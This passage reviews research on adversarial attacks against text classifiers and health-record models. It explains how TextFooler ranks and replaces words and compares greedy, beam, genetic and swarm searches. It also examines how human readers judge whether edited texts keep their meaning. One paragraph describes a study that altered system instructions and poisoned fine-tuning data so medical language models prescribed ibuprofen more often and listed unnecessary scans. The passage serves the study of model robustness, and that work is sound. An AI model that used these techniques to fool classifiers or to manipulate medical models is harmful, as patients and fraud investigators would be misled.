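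The 99% accuracy is also only half a point higher than a model would get by never flagging fraud. A model with that accuracy could catch every fraud or only a third of them. If it caught only a third, most fraudsters would not need an attack to escape detection.

The CASCADA paper averages only over records that the model first classified correctly, which doesn't remove the imbalance between frauds and honest records. Fursov and colleagues report that HotFlip lowered accuracy by 0.92. Frauds make up 1.5% of the test data, so at least 0.905 of that 0.92 would have to come from honest records misclassified as fraud. The paper also reports that ROC AUC fell by 0.778. The rarity of fraud doesn't distort this measure, but the measure doesn't distinguish lower scores for frauds from higher scores for honest records.

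A clinic might instead want a model to find healthy patients ill so that it can bill more. Watson and Al Moubayed point to American physicians who bill for the largest amount possible. MedAttacker's success rates combine missed illnesses and false alarms. If a quarter of the 1,848 heart-failure test patients were ill, there were 462 of them, so MedAttacker's 426 successes against HiTANet could in principle be almost all missed illnesses or all false alarms.

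### Who can judge an edited record?

Falsifying a patient's record doesn't change whether the patient will develop heart failure. In this sense every edit to the record keeps the label, even one that rewrites the whole history. The label of a film review, by contrast, depends only on its text, so an edit can change it.

Validity is a real constraint only if it requires that a competent reader should still make the same prediction from the edited record. A clinician could judge that, as well as whether the record is medically plausible. Ye and colleagues report no clinician review. They rely on the category rule and state that the result still looks reasonable to humans.

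The paper's own example raises doubts about these replacements. The categories come from software that groups related ICD-9 codes, and they are so broad that all three replacements change the first three digits of the code. One replaces low back pain with a neck complaint. Code 303.93 means alcohol dependence in remission, yet the next two visits still list alcohol abuse. A relapse would explain this, but a clinician might well question it.

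In *SurvAttack*, Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) point out another problem with categories: closely related codes can exclude each other. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are neighbours in ICD-9, but almost no patient has both, and one fracture can't be both open and closed. Their attack adds, removes and replaces codes, and accepts a related code only if patients with the original code usually have the new one too.

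They also reject counting edits as too simple, because one code can matter far more than another. Instead, they use a neural network to turn the original and altered records into vectors, whose cosine similarity must be at least 0.90. The attack targets survival models that estimate how long a patient has until an acute kidney injury. One model, DeepSurv, ranked 69% of comparable patient pairs correctly before the attack and 6% after it. With random edits, it still ranked 56% correctly. The attack uses the true order of events, which a real attacker might not know, to choose whose estimate to raise.

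SurvAttack added a heart attack diagnosis in 12.4% of its attacks, more often than any other diagnosis. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite evidence that a heart attack makes acute kidney injury 2.6 times as likely, and take the model's reaction as a sign of what it has learned. But given that evidence, the model is right to change its estimate, and a doctor who read the edited record would change theirs too. These edits passed the similarity threshold because similarity was measured with a network trained on survival data rather than judged by a clinician.

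Detectors don't show whether an altered record is plausible either. Watson and Al Moubayed trained a detector on how much each feature contributed to RETAIN's prediction, and it recognised LAVA's changes to MIMIC-III records with 77% accuracy. But it responds to unusual behaviour in the model, so it could flag a plausible record or miss an implausible one.

A useful review would mix edited and unedited records, hide which is which, and ask several clinicians about plausibility and risk. This wouldn't work for the fraud data, because whether a claim is fraudulent may depend on whether the treatment took place. The records average only 5.75 tokens, so an auditor would need the clinic's files to check.

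### Newer health-record models

Researchers now train models on very large collections of records before applying them to a particular disease. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one to generate the codes of a patient's next visit, then used it to forecast dementia and knee osteoarthritis (*Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*). There seem to be few, if any, published attacks that edit codes to fool such models.

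Rajamohan and colleagues point out that chronic diagnoses recur from visit to visit, so a model can score well by repeating old codes unless the test separates new diseases from repeated entries. Any test of attacks on visit records will have to deal with the same problem. Deleting every earlier diabetes code may stop a model from predicting diabetes at the next visit, but it also removes the evidence a doctor would have used.

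Work on medical language models has mostly used other kinds of attack. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes attacks that change either the instructions a third-party system adds to a patient's notes or the data used to fine-tune the model. The tests used OpenAI models from 2024 and 1,200 notes from MIMIC-III, and the attacker's goals included getting the model to prescribe ibuprofen more often and to produce long lists of unnecessary scans. When the attacker changes only the instructions, the patient's notes stay the same, so every distance in this section would be zero.

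## Synonym replacement checked by human readers

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack that replaces one word in a film review. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" switches the classifier's answer from negative to positive, although the review is still negative. *Double Perturbation* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows another one-word replacement, in a review that said a film, in its best moments, "resembles a bad high school production of grease". The attack changed "bad" to "great", and the classifier answered positive. That answer may have been correct, because the new wording is close to a compliment.

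Both edits have a Levenshtein distance of 1. The first review has ten words and the second has sixteen, so the normalised WER is 0.10 for the harmless edit and 0.06 for the one that changes the meaning. Synonym-replacement attacks therefore add constraints meant to reject words like "great" in this position. Several groups have asked human readers whether the constraints work.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

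Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, present TextFooler, a black-box attack that reads the target model's confidence scores. It begins by ranking the words. For each word w in a text X with label Y, it deletes the word and records how far the model's score for Y falls:

importance of w = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word alone changes the label, TextFooler computes the word's importance by adding the drop in the original label's score to the rise in the new label's score. Suppose a classifier scores a review 0.90 for negative and 0.10 for positive. If deleting "estranged" lowers the negative score to 0.40 and raises the positive score to 0.60, the label changes, and the word's importance is 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00.

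TextFooler skips function words such as "the" and starts with the most important remaining word. It looks up that word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space and takes at most 50, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Ordinary embeddings place "good" and "bad" close together because they occur in similar sentences, so Jin and colleagues used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler then drops any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word.

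The last filter compares the whole text with and without the replacement. A sentence encoder (a network that turns a text into one vector) processes both versions, and the cosine similarity of their vectors must exceed a threshold. If any remaining candidates change the label, the attack uses the one among them with the highest similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the score for the original label and moves on to the next word. In one review, the attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

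The paper's text describes a sentence filter that compares each candidate with the original, but its pseudocode compares each candidate with the partly edited version. The difference matters because small changes can add up when the filter doesn't check against the original. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.85 are about 32 degrees apart, so two such steps in the same direction leave the text about 64 degrees from the original, at a similarity of only 0.445.

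One target model was BERT, a pre-trained language model from 2018 that researchers fine-tuned for each task. On single-sentence film reviews, TextFooler lowered its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDb, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed. Without the sentence filter, accuracy on the single-sentence reviews would have fallen only a little further, to 6.2%, so the filter was stopping few attacks.

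Jin and colleagues also had two native English speakers judge 100 altered film-review sentences, mixed with the originals. Their labels for the altered and original versions agreed in 92% of cases, and the average grammar score fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5. They also rated each pair of sentences as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average rating was 0.91.

The same paper lists some failures. TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other", using a synonym for another sense of "show". The paper also notes that a harmless change in one task can be an error in another. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would hardly affect the tone of a review. But if a caption mentions a running kid in a red hat, it follows that a kid is running, but it doesn't follow that a girl is.

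### Four constraints and ten judges

Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on text attacks into four groups and illustrate them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. The constraint on overlap limits how many characters or words may differ from the original. The fourth constraint, non-suspicion, requires the text to look unaltered, and "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks it.

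An attack doesn't have to satisfy all four. Even a replacement that keeps the meaning can change the correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a task that sorts passages into modern and early modern English.

Morris and colleagues then tested TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which evolves a population of edited texts. Their developers claim that both attacks preserve meaning and grammar and avoid suspicion. For each combination of attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 successful examples and collected ten answers per example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues had proposed an average of 4, "agree", as the minimum.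 TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar checker, found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were mistakes people seldom make. For example, "a" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", occurred 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts.

To measure suspicion, the study asked workers to judge whether individual sentences about films were real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They judged 57% of TextFooler's sentences and 19% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered.

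TextFooler's meaning score on film sentences averaged 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which looks much worse than the 0.91 that Jin and colleagues reported. The target models and judges differed, but Morris and colleagues think the wording of the question also matters. People tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the message.

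### Choosing the thresholds from the answers

Morris and colleagues used further surveys to set stricter limits. Workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, the researchers raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9. They give TextFooler's original limit as 0.5, although Jin and colleagues report 0.7. They then generated attacks at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and again collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples. At 0.98, the judges agreed on average that the attacks preserved the meaning.

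The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, searches the same way TextFooler does but applies both new limits and rejects any edit that makes LanguageTool report a new error. The table shows results against BERT, with TextFooler's figure first in each cell. In SNLI and MultiNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers didn't collect ratings of meaning for these two datasets.

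| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5) | Texts with added grammar errors | Attack success rate | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 3.41 / 4.06 | 52.8% / 0% | 85.0% / 13.9% | 71.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 / 3.94 | 61.2% / 0% | 93.2% / 5.3% | 87.9 |
| Film sentences | 3.37 / 4.18 | 28.3% / 0% | 86.6% / 10.6% | 76.0 |
| SNLI | | 26.7% / 0% | 94.5% / 7.2% | 87.3 |
| MultiNLI | | 20.1% / 0% | 95.1% / 14.8% | 80.3 |

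The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. On film sentences, a model that starts at 86.0% accuracy would be 76.9% accurate after the stricter attack and 11.5% accurate after the original one. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered film sentences fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

The word-similarity limit lowered the success rate the most. Removing it alone raised the rate on film sentences from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

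Most of TextFooler's success depended on replacements that the stricter limits forbid. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to current synonym attacks when the attacks must preserve meaning and grammar, but they leave open how well BERT would handle careful paraphrases. The limits also reject some reasonable edits. TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", while TFAdjusted found no permitted edit for that review. A low success rate after strict filtering could therefore mean that the model is robust or that the filter rejects too many reasonable edits.

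Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that the models are still fragile. They first change a few words of a test sentence, which may alter its meaning, and then look for a single synonym replacement that changes the model's answer to the new sentence. For BERT, they found a sentence vulnerable to such a replacement near 98.7% of the test examples, after changing 1.4 words on average.

But some of their synonyms were poor, such as the pair "bad" and "unhealthy". In a check of 100 sentences with three annotators each, the synonym replacement left the perceived sentiment unchanged in 71% of the constructed sentences and 85% of the original ones. The search also has many chances to succeed, because it needs to find only one vulnerable sentence near a test example. It therefore shows that vulnerable sentences are common near ordinary ones, but not how often an attacker could disguise a particular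 message.

Invalid edits can also affect retraining. If an attack makes a negative review positive, retraining on it as negative teaches the model a wrong answer. Jin and colleagues found that retraining on TextFooler's examples raised BERT's after-attack accuracy on film sentences from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds and found no significant change with either TextFooler's or TFAdjusted's examples. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly with TextFooler's examples and rose slightly with TFAdjusted's.

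### Synonyms for another sense

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examines where the bad replacements come from. One source is WordNet, the dictionary PWWS uses, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. For "recommend", it gives "commend" in the sense of praising something, and "urge" and "advocate" in the sense of pushing for something. PWWS pools these lists, so it may change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it".

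A study examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on news articles, which replaced 26,600 words in total. About 20% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the article, and 75% were synonyms for another sense of the word. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a verb in another tense. The attacks replaced more than six words per article on average, so few articles can have had only synonyms for the right sense.

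These percentages depend on software that predicts which sense a word has in its sentence. A wrong prediction can make a good synonym look like a mismatch, and some WordNet senses differ only very slightly. The true share of bad replacements may therefore be lower, though for PWWS it is probably still too high.

Embeddings and language models produce even fewer dictionary synonyms. Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced in the same kind of news article. The table shows the average number of those 30 in each group. In the second row, BERT fills in a blank where the word was, and in the third it is given the word and generates alternatives.

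| Source of candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Other-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Forms of the same word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee treat the candidates in "everything else" as mostly unsuitable, but they had no human readers check them. Some words can replace each other in a review without being listed as synonyms. Still, so few candidates are clear synonyms that the quality of an attack depends heavily on its filters.

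### What the filters let through

Chiang and Lee measured how well the word-similarity filter separates synonyms for the intended sense of a word from other replacements. Their measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance in this test. The filter scored 0.980 against antonyms and at least 0.900 against random words, but only 0.627 against synonyms for another sense. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.433, worse than chance, because, for example, "recommends" is closer to "recommend" in the embedding space than "commend" is.

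A higher threshold thus favours changes of tense or number over real synonyms. TFAdjusted's change from "film" to "films" fits this pattern. Chiang and Lee found many such replacements in its output, and they were often ungrammatical.

The grammar checker, LanguageTool, should have caught the ungrammatical ones. To test it, they took 1,039 news texts in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors per text, or at most 22% of those they had introduced. The 0% in the table for TFAdjusted therefore means only that LanguageTool found no new errors. Since the attack discards every edit that LanguageTool flags, the errors that LanguageTool misses will accumulate in its output.

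The sentence filter was no better at detecting changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each news text and measured the similarity in a window around each replacement, as TextFooler does. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did. Even when the replacements were random common words, the similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold around 0.85 or lower. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks that target the sentence encoders behind such filters directly, by replacing words with antonyms while keeping the similarity score as high as possible.

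### Can people do better?

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) examines whether people can find better synonyms than software. In the study, 43 Mechanical Turk workers were asked to replace single words in IMDb reviews so that RoBERTa, which was 93.8% accurate, would misclassify them. Workers saw the model's confidence after every change, along with colours showing how strongly each word influenced it. They had to make at least 15 attempts per review and preserve its meaning and grammar.

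The participants changed the label of 48.8% of the 170 reviews. Their success rate had been 86% in an earlier practice task without the rules on meaning and grammar. The researchers then ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews, including BAE, which gets replacement words from BERT, and SememePSO, which uses a dictionary of small units of meaning. They recruited 120 other people to rate the sentiment of the results from 1 to 5 and another 120 to rate how natural the text sounded. Each text received about 3.5 ratings on average.

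| Attacker | Attack success rate | Successful edits that kept the sentiment | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People kept the sentiment less often than any of the programs did. They kept it in 90% of the edits that failed to fool the model and 58% of those that succeeded. Many of the successful edits probably worked by changing the sentiment, which an accurate model should detect.

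Among the successful edits that kept the sentiment, most differences in naturalness between edits by people and by programs were not statistically significant. The researchers left out 80 texts whose sentiment ratings averaged exactly 3, so the percentages do not cover the most ambiguous cases.

The human attackers' 10.9 queries exclude those used to colour the words, while TextFooler's 515 include those it uses to rank words. Testing each word of an average IMDb review once takes about 215 queries, so the human advantage that Mozes and colleagues emphasise is much smaller than the table suggests.

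Their example of an altered review shows how TextFooler can score so highly for sentiment. The reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". This reverses the phrase's meaning, but raters still gave the whole review 1.0, the most negative sentiment score possible, because the rest of the text made the reviewer's opinion clear.

### A survey of 378 readers

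*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the broadest of these comparisons, covering nine word-replacement attacks on classifiers for film and business reviews. Of the 378 participants, 200 came through the research platform Prolific and the rest through universities and social networks. Each text had at most 50 words.

Participants first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time. For each text, they labeled it positive or negative, judged its grammar, rated how clear its meaning was, and guessed whether a computer had altered it. They then tried to pick out the changed words in four more altered texts, and finally compared each of these texts with its original.

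| Attack | Label matched the dataset | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| Faster GeneticAttack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| Improved GeneticAttack | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
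| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | |

The three attacks that use a language model to suggest words (BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack) all rank in the lower half for how often readers gave the altered text its original label. A language model suggests words that fit the sentence, but these can reverse its meaning, since "great" fits before "high school production" as well as "bad" does. BAE and CLARE both scored 55.4%, which is close to what guessing between the two possible labels would give.

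Dyrmishi and colleagues write that participants would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But participants also disagreed with the dataset's labels on 11% of the unaltered texts. If the attacks didn't affect that disagreement, they made about 19% of the labels wrong (1 − 71.9/88.8). Assuming the same 11% disagreement on unaltered texts, the attacks that Fursov and colleagues showed to crowd workers would also have made about a fifth of the labels wrong.

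The number of changed words made no detectable difference to whether readers chose the right label, which counts against using edit counts to measure validity. It did affect suspicion and clarity. The researchers deliberately showed equal numbers of lightly and heavily edited texts, so the averages don't describe what each attack typically produces. The edits changed up to 40% of the words, but the two genetic attacks never change more than 20%, which may partly explain their good results for suspicion and meaning.

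The grammar results suggest a coding error. The paper reports that participants suspected 44.6% of texts with grammar errors and 73.0% of texts without them, and concludes that errors don't explain suspicion. But participants were asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis swapped the answers, participants suspected ungrammatical texts more often, as one would expect.

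A swap would also resolve two other puzzles. CLARE had the most texts with errors when participants saw the texts alone, but the fewest added errors when they also saw the originals. BERT-Attack showed the reverse. Participants also seemed to find fewer errors in more heavily edited texts, while LanguageTool found more.

### Different answers about the same attack

The human studies seem to disagree about TextFooler, but mostly because they asked different questions:

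| What readers judged | Study | TextFooler's texts | Unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Jin and colleagues | 92% same as for the original | |
| Label | Mozes and colleagues | 93% kept | |
| Label | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 85.9% matched the dataset | 88.8% |
| Meaning | Morris and colleagues | 3.28 out of 5 | |
| Meaning | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 2.47 out of 4 | |
| Suspicion | Morris and colleagues | 57% judged altered | 19% |
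| Suspicion | Dyrmishi and colleagues | 61.5% judged altered | 21.4% |

After synonym replacement, readers usually still recognise a text's sentiment, but they don't think its meaning is well preserved, and they suspect that a computer was involved in about three cases out of five. The two studies that measured suspicion found similar rates, although they used different participants and texts.

The meaning of the fall in success rate under the stricter limits depends on what counts as a valid attack. If a text only has to deserve its original label, most of TextFooler's edits to reviews were valid. Multiplying its 86.6% success rate on film sentences by the 92% label agreement from Jin and colleagues gives a valid success rate of about 80%. This is a rough estimate, because the 86.6% comes from attacks on BERT and the 92% from attacks on a recurrent network. TFAdjusted's success rate was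 10.6%, so on this definition the stricter limits removed mainly valid attacks. If an edit must preserve the text's whole meaning, the 80% is far too high.

Which definition fits depends on the task. In sentiment classification, a review can lose a detail or gain an absurd phrase and still be negative. In SNLI, changing "kid" to "girl" is enough to make the old label wrong, so the stricter definition is easier to defend there.

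### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Much of the literature assumes that an adversarial change to a text should be hard to notice. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats imperceptibility as a necessary property of an attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that practical attacks must be hard to notice and preserve grammar and meaning, but accepts visible errors when the purpose is only to make a model more robust. The idea comes from attacks on images, where a person can't see a small change in the pixels, whereas anyone who has the original text can see a replaced word.

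In *Why should adversarial perturbations be imperceptible?* (2022), Chen, Gao and colleagues question the assumption that readers must not notice an attacker's changes. People who receive spam never see an earlier draft, so they can't tell what changed. The spammer needs the message to pass the filter and still persuade some of them. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone who distributes an illegal PDF. The people who download it know that someone has altered it to avoid detection, and they don't mind as long as they can read it.

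Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that many harmful texts have to convince people. A phishing email with strange vocabulary may get past the filter but fail to fool its reader. Their claim that invalid or unnatural texts have a negligible effect on people seems too strong, though, given their own figures. Suppose a filter lets through 20 of 1,000 ordinary phishing emails and 600 of 1,000 altered ones. If readers suspect 21% of the ordinary emails and 60% of the altered ones, about 16 ordinary and 240 altered emails reach readers without raising suspicion. The attacker does much better by sending the altered emails, even though each one is less convincing.

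The paper acknowledges that the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation. Someone posting hate speech needs readers to understand it, and it hardly matters whether they suspect a computer altered it. For a plagiarised essay, avoiding suspicion may be all that matters. The direction of the attack also matters. When Jin and colleagues attacked a fake-news detector, they found it easy to make real articles look fake, but much harder to make fake articles look real, as a propagandist would want.

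### Replacing the human judges

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* gives the cost of human ratings as the reason for using automatic measures. Human ratings are fairly cheap for a finished set of attacks. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per rating of meaning, so ten ratings for each of 100 texts cost $60 before fees. But human ratings are too expensive for filtering candidates during the search. TextFooler queried BERT 166 times per film-review sentence, using about 20 queries to rank the words and the rest to test candidates. Ten ratings for each of those candidates would cost nearly $90 per sentence.

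A large language model could answer the same questions at every step. Morris and colleagues already suggested training a model to tell real passages from altered ones, as their human judges had done. Researchers would need to compare such a judge with people before relying on it, and a simple agreement rate would be misleading. In the survey of 378 readers, a judge that declared every label intact would have been right for 72% of the altered texts and for 86% of TextFooler's, without detecting any invalid edits. A better test would report separately how many invalid edits the judge catches and how many valid ones it rejects.

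Human answers also vary. In the first survey by Morris and colleagues, the most common of the five answers received about five of the ten votes on average. A model that always gives the most common answer would therefore agree with a randomly chosen worker about half the time, so a low agreement rate with individual workers need not mean that the model's judgments are poor.

The experience with LanguageTool suggests that the same judge shouldn't both select edits and score them. An attack that tries candidates until a language model accepts one will also find edits that the model wrongly accepts. The final score should come from people, or at least from a judge that the attack couldn't query during its search.

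## Comparing attacks under equal search conditions

TFAdjusted fooled BERT far less often than TextFooler did, although the two attacks search in the same way and differ only in the edits they allow. An attack with looser limits on edits can therefore seem to have a better search method. To compare two search methods, researchers have to give both the same permitted edits and the same number of queries, but papers that introduce a new attack often keep neither the same.

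### Four parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe how their library builds every attack from four parts:

- The goal function decides which model outputs count as a success, such as any wrong label.
- The transformation proposes edits, such as swapping a word for one of its neighbours in an embedding space.
- The constraints reject some of those edits.
- The search method decides which of the remaining candidates to try, and in what order.

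The transformation and the constraints together define the search space, which is the set of edited texts the attack may use.

Morris and colleagues sort 16 published attacks this way. Five of those that target classifiers take their replacement words from the same adjusted embeddings, but together they use four different sets of constraints and three search methods. If one of the five succeeds more often than another, the reason may be a better search method or weaker constraints.

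Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give two examples of comparisons between attacks with different constraints. TextFooler's developers compared it with GeneticAttack, although TextFooler filters edits with a sentence encoder and GeneticAttack with a language model. Another group claimed that its sampling method beat GeneticAttack, but it had dropped the constraints that preserve meaning.

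### How many candidates are there?

Suppose a text has ten words, the vocabulary has 1,000, and the attacker replaces exactly two words. There are 45 ways to choose the two positions and 999 new words for each:

45 × 999² ≈ 45 million candidates

Limiting each word to 50 substitutes leaves 45 × 50² = 112,500 two-word edits. If a constraint then rejects 90% of the substitutes for each word, only 45 × 5² = 1,125 edits remain, a 99% reduction. A modest change to a similarity threshold can therefore have a large effect on the success rate.

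If the attacker may change any number of words, a text with W words and T substitutes for each has

(T + 1)^W − 1

edited versions, because each word can stay as it is or take one of T other values. With ten words and 50 substitutes, that is about 10¹⁷. No attacker can try them all, so every practical attack searches only a small part of the space.

### Greedy, beam and genetic search

A greedy search tests every permitted single-word replacement, keeps the one that most lowers the score for the correct label, and repeats the process on the resulting text. Beam search keeps the best b texts at each step instead of one.

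Suppose a classifier gives the wrong label a score of 0.10, and the prediction changes to that label once its score passes 0.50. Replacement A alone raises the score to 0.40, B to 0.35 and C to 0.15. A and B together raise it to 0.45, as do A and C, but B and C raise it to 0.60. Greedy search picks A first, so it fails within two edits. Beam search with a width of two keeps both A and B after the first edit, so it finds the pair B and C.

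TextFooler's cheaper kind of greedy search first ranks the words by deletion and then tests substitutes for one word at a time. For ten words with 50 substitutes each, two edits would take these numbers of queries, ignoring repeated texts:

| Search | Queries for two edits |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 112,500 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 500 + 8 × 450 = 4,100 |
| Greedy search | 500 + 450 = 950 |
| Greedy search with ranking | 10 + 50 + 50 = 110 |

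A genetic search keeps a population of edited texts. In each round, it combines pairs of them, favouring those closest to changing the label, then replaces one random word in each new text with the best available substitute. With a population of 60, a round could take about 3,000 queries in this example. Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population, but moves each member towards the best text that member has found so far and the best that any member has found.

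### Holding the search space fixed

Yoo and colleagues ran these methods in three fixed search spaces. One took substitutes from the adjusted embeddings, one from WordNet, and one from HowNet, a dictionary based on small units of meaning. Each space had its own constraints, which applied to every search method. The original genetic and swarm attacks could combine two texts into one that broke the constraints, so the researchers added a check to prevent this.

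The target models were BERT and a recurrent network. The table shows the results for BERT on 500 single-sentence film reviews. It gives the success rate, then the mean number of queries per success. The attacks had no query limit, though the two population methods stopped after 20 rounds.

| Search | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 17.6% / 12 | 53.4% / 24 | 48.8% / 49 |
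| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% / 29 | 54.0% / 40 | 53.6% / 59 |
| Greedy | 20.6% / 35 | 59.4% / 69 | 78.6% / 214 |
| Beam, b = 8 | 21.8% / 175 | 65.8% / 303 | 81.2% / 632 |
| Genetic | 21.8% / 516 | 65.6% / 1,063 | 80.0% / 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 21.8% / 2,413 | 65.4% / 2,078 | 82.4% / 2,039 |

The search space made more difference than the search method. Replacing words in random order with substitutes from HowNet succeeded more than twice as often as the best search method with substitutes from the embeddings. The similarity thresholds were all 0.9, but they applied to different measures, so the three search spaces were not equally strict.

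The table also shows why we can't tell how much each part contributed when a paper changes two at once. For example, an old attack might rank words by deletion and use the embeddings, while a new one uses particle swarm optimisation and HowNet. The success rate rises from 17.0% to 82.4%, a gain of 65.4 points. Changing only the search would have added 4.8 points, and changing only the space 36.6. The remaining 24 points appear only when both change, because a thorough search helps more when there is more to find. In the new space, the new search adds 28.8 points.

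Elaborate methods often did worse than simple ones. The genetic search used more queries than the beam search of width eight in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and search space, and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm optimisation did slightly better than the beam search on average, by 1.2 points, but needed about six times as many queries, even with one extreme case excluded.

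The best search method also depends on the length of the text. On Yelp business reviews, which are much longer, and with substitutes from WordNet, beam search succeeded 67.3% of the time and took 9,674 queries per success, while ranking by deletion succeeded 54.3% of the time and took 238. On the short sentences of SNLI, ranking sometimes took more queries than plain greedy search, as with the embeddings, where it took 22 and greedy search took 7. Probably so few substitutes met the constraints that testing them all took fewer queries than first testing every word's importance. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for longer ones, unless the number of queries doesn't matter.

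### What a query count leaves out

Attacks with equal success rates can require very different numbers of queries. In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues tested five attacks on a recurrent network that predicts heart failure from visit records, with an edit budget of six. Four of the attacks each succeeded on 94% of records, but their mean numbers of queries were 20, 35, 204 and 7,108.

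The first three attacks also use the model's gradients, but the query count doesn't include gradient computations. The attack with 35 queries took 27.5 seconds per patient and the one with 20 took 0.35 seconds, mainly because the slower attack computes gradients far more often. So the query count is a fair measure of computation only among attackers with the same access to the model.

TextAttack stores the model's output for every text it has tried, and this alone makes GeneticAttack about five times as fast. The same search could therefore have quite different query counts depending on whether a paper counts every request or only new texts.

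### PivotAttack

Greedy and beam search rank candidates by confidence score, which a hard-label attacker can't do. PivotAttack, from March 2026, instead looks for the few words that hold the prediction in place, which Liang and colleagues call the pivot set. For a set of words S, they define

p_S = probability that the label stays the same when S is kept and other words are disturbed

The attack begins by masking random words in a few copies of the text. If the label rarely changes, the attack skips that text to save queries. Otherwise it builds S by repeatedly adding the word that gives the highest p_S, until p_S reaches 0.85. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great" and then, because p_S is still below 0.85, adds "character".

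Estimating p_S for every candidate set would use too many queries, so the attack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the best of several options must be found in a limited number of trials. It spends its queries on the sets that are hardest to separate, and can use up to 80% of the query budget this way. It then replaces the pivot words with near neighbours in the adjusted embeddings, preferring the version most similar to the original text.

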